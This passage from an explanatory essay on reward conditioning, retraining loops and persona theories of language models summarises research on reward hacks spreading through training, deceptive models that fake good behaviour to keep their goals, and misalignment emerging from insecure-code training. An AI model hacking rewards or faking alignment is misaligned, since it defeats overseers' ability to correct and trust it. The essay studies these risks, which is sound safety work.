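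Marks is right about the algorithm as described, but the hack still spreads quickly. Suppose the model reproduces frequencies exactly, each batch of 10,000 episodes replaces the last, and the hack always earns the most. After the first discovery, the model hacks 1 time in 500, so the next batch contains about 20 hacks. These are 4 per cent of that batch's top 500, so the following batch contains about 400 hacks and the one after that about 8,000. People would have a chance to intervene during the first two batches after the discovery, but by the third, hacking is the usual behaviour.

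Marks suggests always drawing a fixed share of the data, such as half, from the original human episodes. In this example, that only delays the takeover by about one batch. The target selects the top 5 per cent by reward, and the hacks fill that group no matter how many ordinary human episodes score below them. The quantilizer's limit on how much more likely an action can become still holds for each round, but the limits multiply across rounds.

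The other two versions behave differently. A satisficer with a fixed target of 100 would not copy an episode that earned 10,000. The commenter suggested that a hack giving full control of the score could also hit a modest target exactly, but the model would copy this only if such episodes were already common among those that earned 100. With exponential weighting, a single hack can dominate training immediately. If it earns 20 points more than the next-best episode, it gets about 485 million times that episode's weight (taking $\beta = 1$), more than enough to outweigh the other 9,999 combined. Marks accepts that in this version the outcome depends on how large the new reward is.

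### Why retraining makes a predictor a better agent

The loop does more than find new strategies. A conditioned predictor can also play badly because it predicts the future actions of the agents in its data, who may be less competent than it is. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining corrects this.

In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only one time in four, because two more diamonds have to follow, so most winners started with a heart. A perfect predictor conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two times in three.

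This is a mistake, because the conditioned predictor would always choose the other two after starting with a diamond. It acts as if a weaker player would take over after its first move. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence". A larger model or more data of the same kind would not fix this, because the prediction about random players is already correct.

Repeatedly retraining the predictor on its own winning games moves it towards perfect play, even though each step is still accurate prediction of winning games. The players in the data always follow a first diamond with two more, so a first diamond always wins. With conditioning alone, the odds of starting with a diamond are 1:2 and the win rate is 67 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for random play. Each round of retraining doubles the odds, to 1:1, 2:1 and then 4:1, and the win rate rises to 75, 83 and then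 90 per cent.

Retraining also corrects false confidence. Douglas and colleagues built a game in which a player sets 15 switches to open a padlock. The last five digits of the code changed from game to game, and the experts in the data knew them. Because the experts always set those switches correctly, the model learned to predict that the padlock would open once they were set, even when it had set them itself without knowing the code. Training the model on its own games, labelled with their true results, cut a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

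These weaknesses may be useful for safety. A model that predicts incompetent play later on will avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, including many dangerous ones. Retraining a model on its own successes removes these limits, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately preserve them in powerful models.

They also prove that repeated conditioning on success converges on an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Their proof assumes a single goal, which each episode either reaches or misses. Upside-down reinforcement learning and online decision transformers take many different commands and learn from whatever each stretch of behaviour achieved. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of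 loop converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments.

When the environment is nearly deterministic, they show that behaviour is nearly optimal after any finite number of rounds. They extend this to an unlimited number of rounds in two special cases and when the policy always keeps some random exploration. In more random environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the success rate jump. Their analysis covers finite environments and ignores network errors and limited data, so it does not guarantee that a real system will converge.

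Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then retrained it on its own games. Before retraining, when it was conditioned on winning and moved first against a random opponent, it averaged 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, it averaged 0.83.

The model also improved when it was not conditioned on winning. Its score when moving first rose from 0.57 to 0.77, higher than the original model had scored with the condition. Its score when moving second did not improve, and the retraining data contained no games in which it moved second. Imitating the games it had played when conditioned on winning is enough to explain these results, but the model now did by default what had previously required the condition.

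## Whether the network itself acquires a goal

After retraining, the tic-tac-toe model of Douglas and colleagues played well even without being asked to win. The network may have acquired a goal, or its default prediction may just have shifted from a random player to a good one. Both kinds of network would make the same moves in an ordinary game. But a network that only predicts a reward-seeking agent should play badly whenever the prompt describes a bad player, while a network that is itself such an agent would play badly only when that served its goal.

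### Why the goal might stay in the prompt

Because a decision transformer also has to predict losing episodes, training penalizes a network that always seeks reward. The target return is an input, so the weights have to store which actions go with which returns, but they don't need to store a preference for high returns.

Joseph Bloom, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), looked for these associations inside a very small network. The network had to cross a grid to a green square while obstacles moved at random. Reaching the square earned up to 1 point, and hitting a wall or an obstacle subtracted 1 point and ended the episode. With a target reward of −1 the network usually crashed, with a target of 0 it usually survived without reaching the square, and with a target of 0.9 it usually reached the square.

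The network had a single layer with two attention heads (which move information from one input to another) and a block of ordinary neurons. Bloom disabled each part in turn by fixing its output at its average, while leaving the target in place. Without the first head, the network entered the green square from above even when the target was −1. Without the second, it walked into obstacles even when the target was 0.9. Specific parts of the network had therefore learned to avoid the square or the obstacles.

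The part of the network that encodes the view of the grid also gave a default push to move forward whenever the green square was directly ahead, whatever the target. By Bloom's rough estimate, the push was 1.42 for the green square, 0.27 for an empty square and −3.17 for a wall. The push for the green square arose partly because the software happens to code that square as 8 and an empty square as 1, and the network received these codes as quantities. At low targets, other parts of the network overrode the push, so it was more like a habit than a goal.

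Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. A one-layer network that processes one moment at a time also has little capacity to plan, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

Even if the goal stays in the prompt, the simulated agent can do harm, such as the fraud in the paperclip example. A capable enough simulated agent might also work out that a model is generating its words and try to use this to influence the outside world. The distinction matters mainly because the operator of a true predictor can remove the agent by changing the prompt.

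### Planning inside a predictor

To predict a strong chess player's next move, a model has to work out a strong move. Hubinger and colleagues expect models trained on human text to develop machinery for long-term planning, because humans plan, even if the models use it only to predict the next word. Later training could put that machinery to another use.

They also expect a competent predictor to plan its own computation. A model that predicts what will appear on a web forum tomorrow can't simulate the whole world, so it has to choose what to model in detail. They conclude that such a predictor will be, "in some capacity", a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself runs an optimization process. This would make it an optimizer by internal search, but the search would serve accurate prediction, not the reward named in the prompt. It could still go wrong if the model searched over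 algorithms and ran a harmful one, or treated the outside world as a resource for making predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think that predictive training is less likely than other training to produce a deceptive model, meaning one that performs well in training only to protect some other goal. A deceptive model needs to store only its own goal, because it can infer what its trainers want. It can therefore be much simpler than a model that stores the trainers' goal if that goal is complicated, such as satisfying human preferences. The difference is small if the trainers want accurate prediction, which is already a very simple goal. There is still some difference, because a predictor must also store some idea of how its data are collected, and a deceptive model's goal might be simpler than that. Predictive training also doesn't directly reward long-term planning and only slightly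 rewards a model for understanding its own situation, both of which deception requires.

The evidence since then has mostly supported them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from pre-training alone at 1 to 5 per cent, down from 5 to 10 per cent in early 2024, because models had remained predictors through substantial scaling. (Pre-training is the initial, purely predictive phase.)

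This argument doesn't automatically extend to a language model retrained as a decision transformer. The loss is still predictive, but the data may be very different from ordinary text. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues see no particular reason to expect the retrained model to keep the original's safety properties.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues use "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves a predictive model fixed on one condition and does not create an agent. If this is true, developers can choose a safe condition and design the reward to select it. Otherwise, training may produce an agent that keeps pursuing its objective whatever the condition. Hubinger and colleagues consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail.

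The first possibility starts with a model that predicts a very helpful agent. Fine-tuning no longer requires the model to predict anyone else, so most of its information about other characters becomes unnecessary. Training might remove all of that information and keep only the helpful agent's optimization process, which would then select the outputs directly.

The second concerns how much information it takes to store the condition. A fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model gets it from the prompt. A full description of the right kind of helpful agent could be long. It might take less information to store an agent with a simple goal of its own, which works out what the trainers reward and does it in order to survive training.

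Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely if the outcome of training depends heavily on its starting point, since fine-tuning starts from a predictor. They suggest guarding against the first failure by mixing ordinary predictive training into the fine-tuning or using a KL penalty, so that the model has to stay good at predicting other things.

Reward conditioning on a fixed, varied log largely avoids both problems. Training requires the network to keep predicting poor play, so it doesn't lose that ability, and the target return is part of the input. But this protection depends on varied data, and the data becomes less varied when developers retrain a network on its own best episodes. If every episode has nearly the same high return, the target carries almost no information, and the network can predict well without using it. Good play is then the default, stored in the weights,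 much as it would be after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Developers could use conditioning instead of RLHF by training a language model on texts that begin with their human ratings and then prompting it with a high rating. RLHF steers a model toward whatever raters score highest, which tends to reduce the variety of its answers. A conditioned model still imitates the whole range of texts that earn the requested rating. The operator can also use it as a quantilizer by requesting a rating that people regularly earn.

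However, the conditioned model tends to perform worse, because it has the harder task of learning what texts of every rating look like. Conditioning on an extreme rating would still favour texts that fool the raters, because such texts are among the highest-scoring, however the model arrives at them. Varied outputs are also less useful in an agent that acts in the world than in a writing tool whose user wants several drafts to choose from.

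### Whether reinforcement learning selects abilities or adds them

If fine-tuning only fixes a condition, it should bring out behaviour that the original model already produced some of the time. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of this is

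$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models (models straight from pre-training) with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models did better when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

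They conclude that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones. This only partly fits the conditioning picture. A model conditioned exactly on correct answers would solve, on its first attempt, every problem that the base model could ever solve. For example, if the base model solves a problem 1 time in 100, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, while the conditioned model would solve it every time. The trained models, however, failed on some problems that the base model could solve. Hubinger and colleagues note a similar departure from conditioning in RLHF, called mode collapse, in which a model settles on one high-scoring kind of answer and neglects others that are equally good.

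Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how such losses can hide real gains. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1 in 8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100 per cent. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the model's range of solutions. In their experiment, 15 more rounds through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

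In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the improvement from reinforcement learning without any reward. They raised the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. They approximated sampling from these new probabilities by repeatedly rewriting an answer from a random point onward and using the base model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's score from 49.6 to 74.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, their method scored 57.3 per cent and reinforcement learning scored 53.7 per cent. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in these tests therefore did not require a goal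 or any information about which answers were right.

This didn't hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the method gave no consistent gain on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. They then let the base model write the answers but changed some of its choices of token (a word or word fragment):

| Who chooses the tokens | Average success on one attempt |
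|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The two models' top choices differed at only about 4 per cent of positions, but using the trained model's choices at those positions recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. A single opening word recovered about a third of it, as a good prompt might.

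Such sparse changes are what conditioning would produce. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ the next token, then

$$p(a \mid s, \text{success}) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

The fraction is 1 for any token that doesn't affect the chance of success, so conditioning changes only the choices that do affect it. An agent that wanted to succeed and otherwise kept to its usual style would change the same choices, so this result can't be used to distinguish a conditioned predictor from an agent.

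*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) presents stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build something new. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on puzzles in which it replaces strings of letters according to fixed rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter, and made many of the problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit.

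The original model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 such problems when given 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, so that if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, it could turn "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the change.

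Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which is close to the retraining loop for conditioned predictors. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies a mistake whenever the attempt containing it succeeds. Their reinforcement learning method compares successes with failures on the same problem, which discourages steps that are more common in the failures. Conditioning on success has the same weakness as imitation, because an exact predictor repeats mistakes as often as they occur in successful attempts.

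Other results suggest that the answer depends on the setting. *KARL* (2026) reports that training a model as an agent with reinforcement learning improved its results at every number of attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve when applied directly to a partly pre-trained model, but only sharpened existing abilities when it followed supervised fine-tuning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model contains. Selection explains much of the improvement in these experiments, but it is no longer a good general account of reinforcement learning.

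### Ability and motive

Showing where an ability came from does not show what a model uses it for. One model might solve a problem because it predicts what a careful mathematician would write, and another because it has learned that correct answers keep it in use, yet both could have the same pass@k curve. A new ability also does not imply a new goal, since a model can learn a shortcut for replacing letters without acquiring one.

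We can learn more about motives from how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) share Janus's view that a predictive model simulates many characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that later training mostly refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

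This explains an otherwise strange result. Models trained to write insecure code, with no reason given, begin to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. On the persona account, sabotaging someone's program suggests a malicious character, while supplying insecure code on request suggests an obedient one. A theory based only on which outputs the training rewarded would not predict the difference.

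Evidence from inside the network offers some support too. Patterns of activity that represent concepts in a pre-trained model usually represent similar concepts after further training. Artificially adding the patterns that are active when the model reads about sycophantic or secretive people makes the Assistant sycophantic or secretive. Apparent goals can also come from characters the model has read about. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and attribute the answer to stories about AI.

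This is good evidence that models reuse characters from pre-training, but it doesn't show whether the network has goals beyond the character's. Marks and colleagues contrast the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant without aims for it, with the view that the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They are unsure how complete the persona account is.

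Anthropic's *persona selection model* may also become less accurate. In the post announcing it, the company notes that training after the predictive phase grew substantially during 2025, and that more of it might make AI models less like personas. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that the chosen character may drift, because reinforcement learning can now use as much computation as pre-training, on very different data. One commenter on *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that the distinction between model and character matters less as the character becomes more unified. If a network plays the same character whatever the prompt, the operator can no longer remove that character by changing the prompt.

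Hubinger's main concern is reinforcement learning on long tasks that affect the real world, such as running a company. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for accidentally selecting a bad persona. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger still ranks it as the greater worry. Hubinger thinks small amounts of reinforcement learning probably just draw out an existing persona, but long tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and enough training on them is likely to produce a coherent agent with long-term goals. Most such agents would have a reason to fake good behaviour so that training did not change their goals. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that developers had not yet done much training of this kind but were clearly moving toward it.

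Reward conditioning on a fixed log of human business decisions would not create this pressure directly. Asking for an extremely high profit could still produce a ruthless plan, but the network would also have to learn to predict cautious and failing managers, and a lower target should produce plans like theirs. If developers repeatedly retrained the network on its own most profitable episodes, the cautious managers would disappear from the data. The network would still be trained only to predict, but almost all of the behavior it predicted would be the successful pursuit of profit.
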